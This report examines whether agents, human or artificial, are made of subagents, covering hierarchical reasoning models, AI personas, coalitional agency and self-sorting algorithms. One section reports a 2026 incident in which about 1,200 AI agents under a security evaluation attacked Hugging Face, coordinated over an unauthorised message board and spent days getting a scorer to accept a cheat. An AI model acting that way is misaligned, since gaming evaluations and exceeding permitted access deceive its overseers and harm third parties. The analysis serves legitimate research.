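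The roles looked different on mazes. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast state with one from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. Replacing the slow state had very little effect until the last step, when the network reads out its answer. The fast "worker" therefore seems to hold the route for most of the process, though the network still needs the slow state to produce a path at the end. Rodrigues and Kang also found that a recurrent transformer with only one state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM did.

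HRM also does not behave much like a system with a planner in charge. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), it tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, and some of these states are wrong answers. A planner directing the search should move on from a wrong answer.

The description also leaves out what determines how the network handles a grid. ARC Prize explains that when HRM solves a puzzle, it receives a grid and a label, but not the puzzle's worked examples. It learned during training what to do with grids that carry that label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that Jolicoeur-Martineau's model works in the same way, and that its accuracy drops to zero if it gets a blank or random label. If anything serves as a goal in these models, it is the label, which comes from outside both levels.

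### Subgoals that nobody wrote

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for hierarchical levels in networks that had only learned to predict what comes next. They recorded simulated agents visiting coloured places in a particular order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were four-legged robots that had to control every joint. The recordings showed what each agent saw and did, but not where it was heading.

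Somebody's next step is easier to predict if you know where she is going, and the networks apparently learned this. On the grid, a simple classifier could identify an agent's current destination from the network's internal activity, and the classifier became more confident as the agent made more moves.

That a classifier can read something from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Rodrigues and Kang could read facts about the puzzle from HRM's states with about 90% accuracy, but erasing the patterns they had read did no more harm than erasing random ones. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tried to use the destinations to control the network. For each destination, they trained a controller that alters the activity in the middle layers:

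$$e\leftarrow e+U e$$

Here e is the list of numbers that makes up the network's activity at that point, and U is a table of numbers specific to one destination. When the researchers switched on the controller for blue, the network produced moves that led to the blue place. By switching controllers on in a new order, they could steer the network through longer sequences of places than any in its training.

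At this stage they still supplied the destinations themselves. They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to choose the controllers and decide when to change them. It learned only from the recordings, though during training it had access to later moves. Training also penalised it according to how much information it passed on. It learned to switch controllers almost exactly when the agents changed destination, although it had no labels for the destinations. Its controllers are much like the options that programmers used to write by hand, which also included a rule for when to stop.

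The researchers then set tasks that gave a reward only for visiting a whole sequence of places correctly. When the original network chose one move at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn anything. Choosing destinations instead makes the search far smaller. With eight destinations to choose from at each of four steps, there are 8<sup>4</sup>, or 4,096, possible sequences, so random choices should succeed once every few thousand attempts. The version that chose controllers learned to succeed most of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier hierarchical method had not managed this after a million attempts.

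One comparison makes it unlikely that the metacontroller imposed this division on a network that didn't contain it. Kobayashi and colleagues normally kept the first network fixed while they trained the metacontroller. When they trained both together with the same objective, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very beginning, and it failed at the later tasks. It found the subgoals only when it had to work with what the first network had already learned from prediction.

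This explains how the network came to have subgoals. The recorded agents went from place to place, so a network that kept track of their destinations could predict their moves better. It doesn't explain why the agents went to those places, because the researchers designed the tasks to send them there and also chose the later rewards. The researchers warn that their results come from a controlled setting. Human writing probably doesn't divide as neatly as a walk between coloured squares, so a similar search inside a language model might find much messier subgoals or none.

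### Does a reasoning model argue with itself?

Some language models learn through reinforcement to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these models reason well because they simulate several people with different personalities and expertise.

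Part of their evidence comes from the text of the models' reasoning. They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by their answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without this training, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that models like V3 don't normally write out their reasoning, so the researchers had to prompt them to do it.

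The judge also divided each piece of reasoning among separate voices and gave each a personality. In a chemistry problem, for example, it found five voices, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested its accuracy on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers, and in two-person debates it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker.

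That is a good result for debates, which have several speakers. A better check here would be to give the judge text by one person who keeps changing her mind, such as a diary entry about whether to accept a job. If the judge counted three people in the diary, the five voices it counted in the chemistry problem would be weak evidence of how many the model contains.

Besides noting a resemblance, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that is active on words like "Oh!" when someone in a conversation is surprised. They boosted this feature while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, each requiring it to combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

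The feature clearly matters, but perhaps not because it starts a conversation. Boosting it also made the model check its results almost six more times per puzzle, which would help someone working alone too. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and three similar habits account for less than a quarter of the improvement, but conversation doesn't necessarily account for the rest. Boosting randomly chosen conversational features gave only about four points more accuracy than boosting randomly chosen features of other kinds, so surprise may help more than conversation does.

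They also trained one copy of a small model on dialogues and another on monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, and then rewarded both for solving arithmetic puzzles. After 40 steps, the copy trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles and the copy trained on monologues solved 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. This is better evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. But a dialogue naturally contains objections and second attempts, and the monologues may have contained fewer of them. Repeating the experiment with monologues that contain as many corrections as the dialogues would help.

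None of these experiments suppresses a single voice. If the sceptic in the chemistry problem is a part of the model, suppressing the features associated with it should leave the model just as good at coming up with ideas but worse at catching errors. Kim and colleagues don't say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Either way, the conversation doesn't explain why the model tries to solve the puzzles. In their reinforcement experiment, 90% of the reward was for a correct answer and 10% for the right format, and the questions and disagreements increased because they helped the model earn that reward.

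### The character, the network and the loop

Anthropic's researchers describe a language model as playing one character instead of several. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model first learns from an enormous amount of text to simulate all kinds of characters. Further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so somebody who chats with the model is dealing with something like a character in a story. This would make sense of some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that the company's model Claude once promised staff that it would bring them their snacks itself, dressed in a blue blazer with a red tie. The claim serves no obvious goal, but a character based on people in text might well make it.

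A character's goals can help predict behaviour even when other goals are involved. A detective in a novel wants to catch the murderer, and knowing this helps readers guess what he will do next, but the novelist may want him to fail until chapter 20. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has anything like the novelist, which they call a source of agency external to the Assistant.

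The software around the model may also explain some goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a coding assistant keeps trying new solutions until a program passes all its tests. The Assistant may be a conscientious character, or training may have given the network a tendency to get tests to pass, whichever character it plays. It's also possible that neither is persistent, and the software simply prompts the model again whenever a test fails. We could find out by changing the character, the network and the software one at a time.

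| What we change | If the goal is the character's | If the goal is the network's | If the goal is the software's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same network plays a lazy character | It gives up | It keeps trying | It keeps trying |
| A different network plays the same character | It keeps trying | It may give up | It keeps trying |
| The software stops sending it back | It keeps trying | It keeps trying | It gives up |

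The results might not match any column. If each of these changes made the assistant give up, its persistence would depend on all three, as a thermostat's control of a room depends on the strip, the wiring and the boiler, and it would be a mistake to look for the one that really has the goal.

The second row also has a practical problem. A different network might fail because it is worse at programming, not because it has stopped trying. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way round this. They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has towards a goal, so they test those abilities separately. Suppose a model has to measure some blocks and then build the tallest tower it can. Choosing blocks at random gives towers of 40 centimetres on average. From how well the model measures and builds on their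 own, we calculate that it could average 80. If it averages 60, it has made half of the improvement it was capable of:

$$\frac{60-40}{80-40}=0.5$$

Everitt and colleagues tested early-2025 models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in this general way and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those scores are now out of date, but the method is still useful because we could calculate such a score for each row of the table. The complete assistant's score wouldn't tell us where its goal is, but comparing the rows would show us which change lowered the score.

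*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with a search inside its network for information about the goal. The agent performed well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which is a reason to include the surroundings among the possible sources of an agent's goals. As before, the results of the search inside the network need caution, because information that researchers can read there may not affect what the agent does.

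The persona view can make predictions that could prove false, though a critic could object that some character will fit anything a model does. If the model is helpful, it is playing a helpful assistant, and if it lies, it is playing a liar. Used like that, the view explains no more than the coffee-seeking part did. One prediction it can make is that, if training selects a whole character, teaching a model one trait should bring along others that tend to go with it in human writing. For example, a model trained only to flatter people about their poems should also become readier to agree with their mistakes in arithmetic. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training text. If they are right, this should improve a model's behaviour in situations that none of the examples mention.

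### Did the group want it, or did its members?

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being evaluated on their computer security skills. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

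The agents exchanged messages, so they were more than a crowd that happened to do the same thing. Their joint effort over several days suggests that they built on what others had found, and an observer could probably predict some of what they did by treating the group as one agent that wanted a high score. But they were all taking the same evaluation, so each may have had its own reason to care what the scorer would accept. In that case, the message board explains how they pursued the aim together, but we still have to explain why each of them had it.

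At least one agent refused to join the effort. The *brief independent investigation* quotes its reasoning, in which it decides that another agent's activity is malicious. The group carried on without it. So a member's aims could differ from the group's, though one refusal doesn't show that the group had an aim of its own.

An experiment in a closed environment, with nothing real to attack, could test whether the individual agents have the aim or whether it depends on the group. Agents without a message board should still try to fool the scorer, though less effectively, if they have the aim individually, but should mostly do the task they were given if it depends on the group. Replacing the agents one by one could also show whether newcomers take up a plan they had no part in making.

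The investigators couldn't run such experiments because they were studying past events. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reprints, three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. One reader still objected that OpenAI's terms for access were too restrictive for an independent investigation. The agents' messages and written reasoning are also weaker evidence about their aims than an intervention would be, because an agent can give a reason that didn't cause its action.

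### Five descriptions, five tests

The table applies the five tests to each description. The verdicts are this report's own.

| | Describes the parts without the goal | Parts do less than the whole | States how parts combine | Evidence fixes the parts | Makes new predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM's planner and worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but they mostly failed |
| Controllers in a predicting network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they succeeded |
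| Voices in a model's reasoning | Partly | Unclear | No | Not yet | Yes, but rival accounts share them |
| The Assistant persona | No | No | Partly | Not yet | Yes |
| The group of agents | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, but untested |

HRM passes the first three tests easily because its designers wrote down the equations. This advantage of artificial systems is limited because a diagram can show the wiring accurately and still be wrong about what the parts contribute. Wang and colleagues' two modules exist, but the names "planner" and "worker" turned out to describe them poorly.

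The controllers are a better explanation than the voices because the researchers named them last. The metacontroller divided the recordings by itself, and the researchers then compared its divisions with the agents' destinations. A judge model divides the text into voices, so the number of voices in the same text could change with a different judge.

The persona and the group fail the second test for the same reason as the firm and its executives. A character who wants to help, or an agent that wants a high score, already has a goal. These descriptions may still help a developer decide which training text to change or which message board to close.

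## Must agents, human or artificial, be made of agents?

Some theorists think that every agent must be a composite agent, made up of cooperating subagents. A weaker version of this claim applies only to capable agents in open-ended settings, where they keep meeting problems that don't fit the concepts they already have.

The strong form leads to the regress, since each subagent would need its own subagents. A defender could say that the smallest parts aren't agents, but then the agents made of those parts are exceptions to the claim. She could also say that agency gradually fades out at lower levels. The weak form avoids the regress, since capable agents could consist of simple ones that have no subagents.

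Richard Ngo is a leading advocate of this idea in AI alignment. In his theory of coalitional agency, an agent's parts bet, bid and vote. He traces the broad idea to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). One of his reasons for it is that he sees similar patterns within people, companies, countries and civilisations, so he expects a good theory of agency to hold at every scale. He also argues that the biggest obstacle to achieving one goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience should develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. He thinks this happens in people's minds.

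Neither reason gives much support for agents below the level of a person. We should expect companies and countries to resemble each other, because both are made of people. The second argument assumes goals that learn and develop strategies, but such goals are already subagents, so it shows only how subagents would behave if we had them.

Ngo's argument from learning is better. Standard decision theory keeps an agent's beliefs apart from its goals, but both use the same concepts. For example, when a girl who wants to be a scientist finds out what scientists do, her beliefs and her ambition change together. Agents also learn rules of thumb by trial and error before they know why the rules work. Ngo thinks such an agent does better keeping several parts with different concepts than forcing everything into one scheme. This supports only the weak form of the claim, since an agent that never has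 to learn a new concept wouldn't need such parts.

However, he defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other, so the number of subagents depends on how strict a standard of consistency we choose. A strict standard gives many small subagents, each concerned with perhaps a single object, and a loose one gives a few large ones, such as a whole ideology.

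### Agency by degrees

The biologist Michael Levin looks for agency in cells and even simpler systems. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, argue that minds evolved gradually from simpler abilities, so no sharp line separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. They count a state as a system's goal if the system has some ability to reach it despite a range of obstacles. By this standard, groups of cells have goals. For example, if the features of a tadpole's face are scrambled, they still move to the correct positions as it turns into a frog.

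*Notes on Compositional Agency*, an online collection of working notes, reads Levin as speaking somewhat metaphorically. On this reading, each part of an agent has slightly less agency than the whole, and the parts aren't agents in exactly the same sense as the whole.

Parts can't be only slightly less agentive than their wholes at every level. Suppose we score agency from 0 to 1 and give a person 1. If her parts score 0.99, their parts 0.98, and so on, we would need 100 levels to reach 0. But there are only about ten levels between a person and an atom, even if we count organs, tissues, cells and molecules separately. For atoms to score 0, the average drop must be about 0.1, and if some drops are small, others must be large. A theory that treats agency as a matter of degree still has to explain the large drops.

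### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang and colleagues tested Levin's approach on the short programs that students learn for sorting numbers, which have no hidden machinery. In standard bubble sort, a single program runs along a row of numbers and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. In the researchers' version, each number, or cell, moves itself left if it is smaller than the number on its left, and right if it is bigger than the number on its right. They rewrote insertion sort and selection sort in a similar way. The row stands for an embryo whose organs have to end up in the right order from head to tail.

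All three versions could sort 100 numbers. The researchers then froze some cells, which could no longer start a swap but could still be moved by other cells. With one frozen cell, the bubble version still made no errors, and with three it made an average of 2.64. The cell versions all made fewer errors than the traditional ones. For bubble sort, this is probably because either of two neighbours can start a swap, so if one is frozen, the other will do it.

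They also looked for what they call delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal temporarily to get closer later. They measured progress by the share of numbers that were bigger than the one before, and found that rows sometimes became less sorted before they improved. In the bubble version, the average net gain after a setback, relative to the size of the setback, rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They concluded that the row was backtracking in response to the damage.

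The rule can produce setbacks like this without any foresight. Take the row 3, 4, 1, 2. Only one number, the 1, is smaller than the number before it. The only swap the rule allows gives 3, 1, 4, 2, in which two numbers are smaller than the one before. Three more swaps sort the row, so by this count it gets worse before it gets better. If we instead count all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, the row starts with four and each swap removes exactly one. By this measure bubble sort never moves away from sorted order, with or without frozen cells. The traditional versions, in which one program controls everything, also showed delayed gratification, so it doesn't depend on giving each cell its own rule.

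In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each cell one of two rules. Partway through the sorting, cells with the same rule tended to cluster, although no cell could detect another's rule. As a control, they gave cells two different labels but the same rule. The table shows the highest share of cells that had a neighbour of their own type. This share was about 0.5 at the start of sorting.

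| Mixture | Same rule, two labels | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Much of the apparent clustering also occurs in the control, presumably because the highest point of a fluctuating number is always above its average. The rules make a difference of between 0.04 and 0.12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises simply because cells with a faster rule reach their places first. It is indeed smallest for the pair of rules with similar speeds, which each needed nearly 2,500 swaps, compared with about 1,100 for selection sort.

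Yet they also describe the clustering as aiming for a particular value, such as 0.69. Settling at a value isn't enough to show this, since a puddle also settles at a particular depth. To show that the row aims for 0.69, someone would have to push the clustering above or below that value and see whether it returned.

When one rule sorted upwards and the other downwards, the row stopped partly sorted, at 38% to 74% depending on the rules. So a stable compromise between conflicting aims doesn't require anyone to negotiate.

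Zhang and colleagues are right that we can understand every part of a system without knowing what it will do. Programmers have studied these algorithms for decades, yet the clustering still surprised the researchers. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that agents must be made of agents. The row reaches its goal through parts that only compare numbers and swap places, and a definition of agency broad enough to include those parts would also include kitchen scales.

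### Does a chess engine have a committee?

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth answers the strong claim with examples of agents that have no subagents. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, and picks the move that guarantees the best score however its opponent replies. The formula encodes the engine's goal, but neither the formula nor the search is trying to win by itself.

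His other example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable theory of its surroundings and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so MC-AIXI-CTW predicts what will happen by weighing many models, then uses those predictions to plan. It has no subagents, but it still learned a wide variety of games from scratch.

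Wyeth also objects that Ngo's theory lacks a base case, a level at which agents are no longer made of smaller agents. Without one, it's hard to say why a lump of steel isn't an agent made of cooperating molecules, which are made of cooperating atoms.

Ngo replied that the division ends at subagents with tasks so narrow that they rarely need new concepts. One might recognise shapes, and another might try to pick up a cup within the next second, valuing success at 1, failure at 0 and knocking the cup over at −10. The cup subagent has so little to plan that the difference between a planner and a rule of thumb hardly matters, and Ngo is open to calling it a utility maximiser with a limited scope.

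This gives the theory a base case but abandons the strong claim, because the cup subagent needs no subagents. It also seems to conflict with another of Ngo's suggestions. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, he has privately proposed that a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds to its place in the wider world in ways that advance its purposes. A part concerned only with a cup and the next second would probably not meet that requirement. The control loops that guided the woman's hand to her cup explain the same reach without assuming that any part is aware.

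The more serious disagreement is about capable agents. Wyeth accepts that subagents may be useful in these, especially if limited models and rules of thumb count as subagents. But Ngo's theory, he says, needs subagents big enough to have different objectives and negotiate over them, and the agent's behaviour must depend on their compromise. Wyeth thinks that optimisation, whether by evolution or training, works against this because it favours agents that pursue their goals effectively, and so tends to turn subagents into mere parts of a machine with a single purpose.

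His example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms that can't survive alone. Some form the float, and others form the stinging tentacles, the digestive system or the reproductive system. They work together so closely that we can predict the colony's behaviour by treating it as one animal and ignoring its members.

Wyeth also repeats Scott Garrabrant's observation that a kidney looks less like an agent than a cell does. If so, agency doesn't decline steadily from wholes to parts. The fact that bodies are made of cells also doesn't show that a robust agent needs subagents. When a cell doubles in width, its surface area quadruples but its volume grows eightfold, so a very large cell couldn't take in food and get rid of waste fast enough. Bodies need many cells for that reason, but computers don't face this limit.

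Ngo accepts that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but he adds that other countries tend to overtake dictatorships. His main answer is again about concepts. The chess program Stockfish can play moves that defy normal chess sense because it has calculated so far ahead. An agent that can't predict the real world so precisely should have a part that can object to a clever plan even if it can't follow the plan's reasoning. For example, a man might find no fault with an investment scheme and still refuse it because schemes that promise so much usually fail.

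That is good advice, but the part that objects needn't have a goal. A smoke alarm can interrupt a cook without wanting anything. Ngo would need to show that the objecting parts also bargain, or pursue their own aims when nobody consults them.

Wyeth says that the best machine-learning systems don't look like coalitions, and that mixtures of experts aren't worthwhile. He seems to be wrong about the second point, since DeepSeek-V3, for one, is a mixture of experts. But its "experts" are blocks of a single network, trained together, and a small routing component picks which of them process each piece of text, so the success of such systems gives little support to Ngo's theory.

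Ngo thinks that coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike if they were good enough at planning, but that this would take planning ability well beyond what he would call superintelligence. Below that level, he says, nobody knows what it means to act "approximately" like an agent with fixed beliefs and goals, because such agents, as theorists now describe them, can't learn new concepts.

Wyeth later moved part of the way towards him. The usual arguments for AIXI assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true theory of the universe, and Wyeth came to doubt that this could ever hold for an agent inside that universe. He now sees Bayesian learning, in which an agent updates the probability of each hypothesis, as one of several ways to combine the advice of experts, including experts who have opinions about only some things. He still isn't convinced by coalitional agency. This is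 consistent with his view of learning, because an "expert" in this sense only makes predictions and needn't have goals, just as a weather forecaster needn't care whether it rains.

### One goal at a time

Jan Kulveit thinks it often makes sense to treat a human mind as a composite agent, and he expects the first general AI to be composite in a similar way. In his view, a composite agent, or superagent, need not be powerful. He counts a university's Tea Appreciation Society as one, although it has much less agency than the students in it.

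Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent about two decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, replied that a human mind is modelled "very poorly" as several agents. He says the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is possible but of little use. He expects the first general AI systems to have separate components too, but not ones that resemble agents.

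His reason, given in a separate online discussion, is that planning a strategy relies heavily on the global workspace, a set of closely connected higher brain areas that can work on only one strategy at a time. Goals do compete in parallel, but mostly through simple associations between situations and rewards. If a man closes a website whenever he feels anxious, he does so because closing it made him feel better before, not because a part of him that wants calm has outwitted a part that wants to write a comment. Mateusz Bagiński agrees that goals mostly take turns in control. Herd admits that all the evidence for this is indirect.

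Another participant described wanting pizza while trying to save money, and being tempted to buy it quickly so as not to notice the cost. That does look like one part of the person deceiving another. On Herd's account, the person may have learned earlier that quick purchases feel better, or may have made the plan with their whole mind and then put it out of their thoughts.

An experiment could distinguish these views by giving dieters hard problems that occupy the workspace while snacks are available under unfamiliar rules. If appetite is a subagent that plans by itself, some dieters should find new ways around the rules while solving the problems. If Herd is right, they should fall back on old habits, such as reaching for the nearest bowl.

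### Bodies and copies

Even if human minds are composite, some of the likely causes of this are missing in AI. Living bodies and their cells have to maintain themselves, which is why Dennett could suggest that neurons compete for the chemicals they need. The weights in a trained network require no upkeep and don't decay when unused. Training might still produce parts with different aims, but it would have to be for another reason.

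Living things also learn almost immediately from what they do. Kulveit told Filan that when he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once. A language model's outputs change the world too, since people post them online or act on them, but in 2024 those changes reached the model's training slowly if at all. That gap has narrowed, as coding agents now see the result of each command they run and developers train models on the results of the models' own actions. But for most models in use, what an agent learns during a task doesn't alter the underlying network.

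The biggest difference may be what counts as one individual. A person has one body and one continuous life. A company can run the same network in thousands of conversations at once, stop any of them, or restart one from an earlier point. Kulveit wrote about AI individuality in *The Pando Problem* (2025), named after a grove of aspens in Utah. Its tens of thousands of trunks grow from one root system, so a visitor could reasonably count it as one tree or as a forest.

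The same choice affects the claim about subagents, because an AI system can easily be made of agents if we call the network the agent and its running copies the subagents. But that labelling gives us no evidence about whether a single copy contains subagents. The copies may also come to pursue different goals, because they receive different instructions and see different events.

Copies of a model can interact in ways that a person's successive selves can't. Ainslie's drinker can't negotiate with the man he will be next Saturday, so he has to guess what he will do then. Two copies can run side by side, exchange messages and perhaps reach an agreement.

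### How far down does a system adapt?

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that living systems delegate adaptation to their lower levels and that most current AI doesn't. An animal's cells and tissues adjust to their own conditions, whereas in a typical AI system only the software near the top learns, and the chips and their basic instructions stay fixed. Bennett defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses data and energy to adapt, so a system can perform very well and still rate poorly by this measure.

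Distributing work among parts isn't enough to count as delegation. A network may run on thousands of processors, but a processor removed from it doesn't go on pursuing the task.

Under Bennett's central theorem, the Law of the Stack, the freedom of one layer limits how adaptable the layer above it can be. As a rough illustration, suppose a delivery firm has three drivers and each can choose among four routes. The office can draw on 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, combinations. If a rule fixes every driver's route, the office has only one combination, however clever its staff are.

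Control that is too tight can also break up a collective. Bennett represents what the whole can do as the policies that every part can follow:

$$\Pi_\omega=\bigcap_{j=1}^{m}\Pi_{\alpha_j}$$

Here Π<sub>αj</sub> is the set of policies open to part j, and Π<sub>ω</sub> is the set open to the collective. Suppose the sales team can work with plans A and B, the repairs team with B and C, and the finance team with B and D, so all three can follow B. If head office then forbids the repairs team from using B, no plan suits all three, and sales and finance can continue with B only by leaving repairs out. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells lose contact with the collective, but he says this is only an analogy.

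He cites human brain cells in a dish that learned the video game Pong from much less experience than a reinforcement-learning program of the time needed. This is evidence that living cells can learn efficiently, but it doesn't show that delegation is the reason. He describes his examples from armies, economies and drone swarms as thought experiments, and he limits his conclusion to the usual design of today's AI. Engineers could extend adaptation to lower levels, for example with chips they can rewire after manufacture.

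Even if he is right, a part can adapt without being an agent. Bones thicken where they carry more weight, but it would be odd to say that they have plans. His argument gives designers a reason to build adaptable parts, but it doesn't require those parts to have goals.

### Buying a planner separately

Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest a different way to divide an agent. They say an effective agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to carry out plans. In a person these are intertwined, but they could be supplied by separate systems, with software to pass information between those systems.

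People already divide agency like this. A client describes her circumstances to a career coach, who suggests a plan that she then carries out. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment for a patient to follow at home supplies both the awareness of the situation and the plan. If the patient is in a coma, the doctor does nearly everything, and only the goals come from the patient.

An AI agent built this way could have no goals in any of its parts except the one that stores them. A basic chess engine already comes close. Its scoring formula serves as a goal, its record of the board as awareness, and its search as planning, and an output component makes the move.

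Whether general planning can be cleanly separated from goals is less certain. People can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it, so planning for a goal doesn't require having that goal. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that developers might find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it aims of its own. One commenter pointed out that the faculties also depend on each other, because a good planner makes plans to find things out. A planner that doesn't know whether a shop is open will include ringing the shop in its plan, so the planner partly controls what the system knows. Parts developed together may therefore work better than parts from different suppliers.

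Like other lists of faculties, this one doesn't explain where the goal comes from. If a user types "book me a table for four" and the software stores that sentence as its goal, the goal comes from the user. This is an advantage for many purposes, because the user can read the goal and change it.

### From people to machines

The chess engine refutes the strong claim when it covers both humans and machines, because a single exception refutes a claim about every agent. It doesn't refute the weak claim, since chess never requires new concepts. MC-AIXI-CTW is a better challenge to the weak claim, but learning a range of games is still much easier than coping with the open world.

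Findings about subgoals should carry over fairly well from people to AI, because planning takes effort for any agent, whatever it is made of. An AI may pick different subgoals, though, because a computer can search much further ahead before it needs to simplify.

Conclusions about inner conflict carry over less well from people to AI systems. The competing interests Ainslie describes arise from the way people discount delayed rewards, and developers can train a program to discount them differently. Even if Herd is right that people lack subagents, it doesn't follow that AI systems will lack them too, because his argument depends on the brain having one workspace for strategy. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once, each planning for a different goal, and give them joint control of one system, which could then have many strategic subagents.

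Large human organisations may also mislead us about groups of artificial agents. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to agree on complicated values, so they fall back on the simplest shared aim, which is to keep the group going. Copies of one model would share values without communicating, because they would all start with the values training gave them. An experimenter could compare a thousand copies of one model with a thousand agents built on many different models, and limit communication within each group. If the conjecture correctly explains why large groups lose their original aims, the mixed group should drift towards preserving itself sooner than the copies do.
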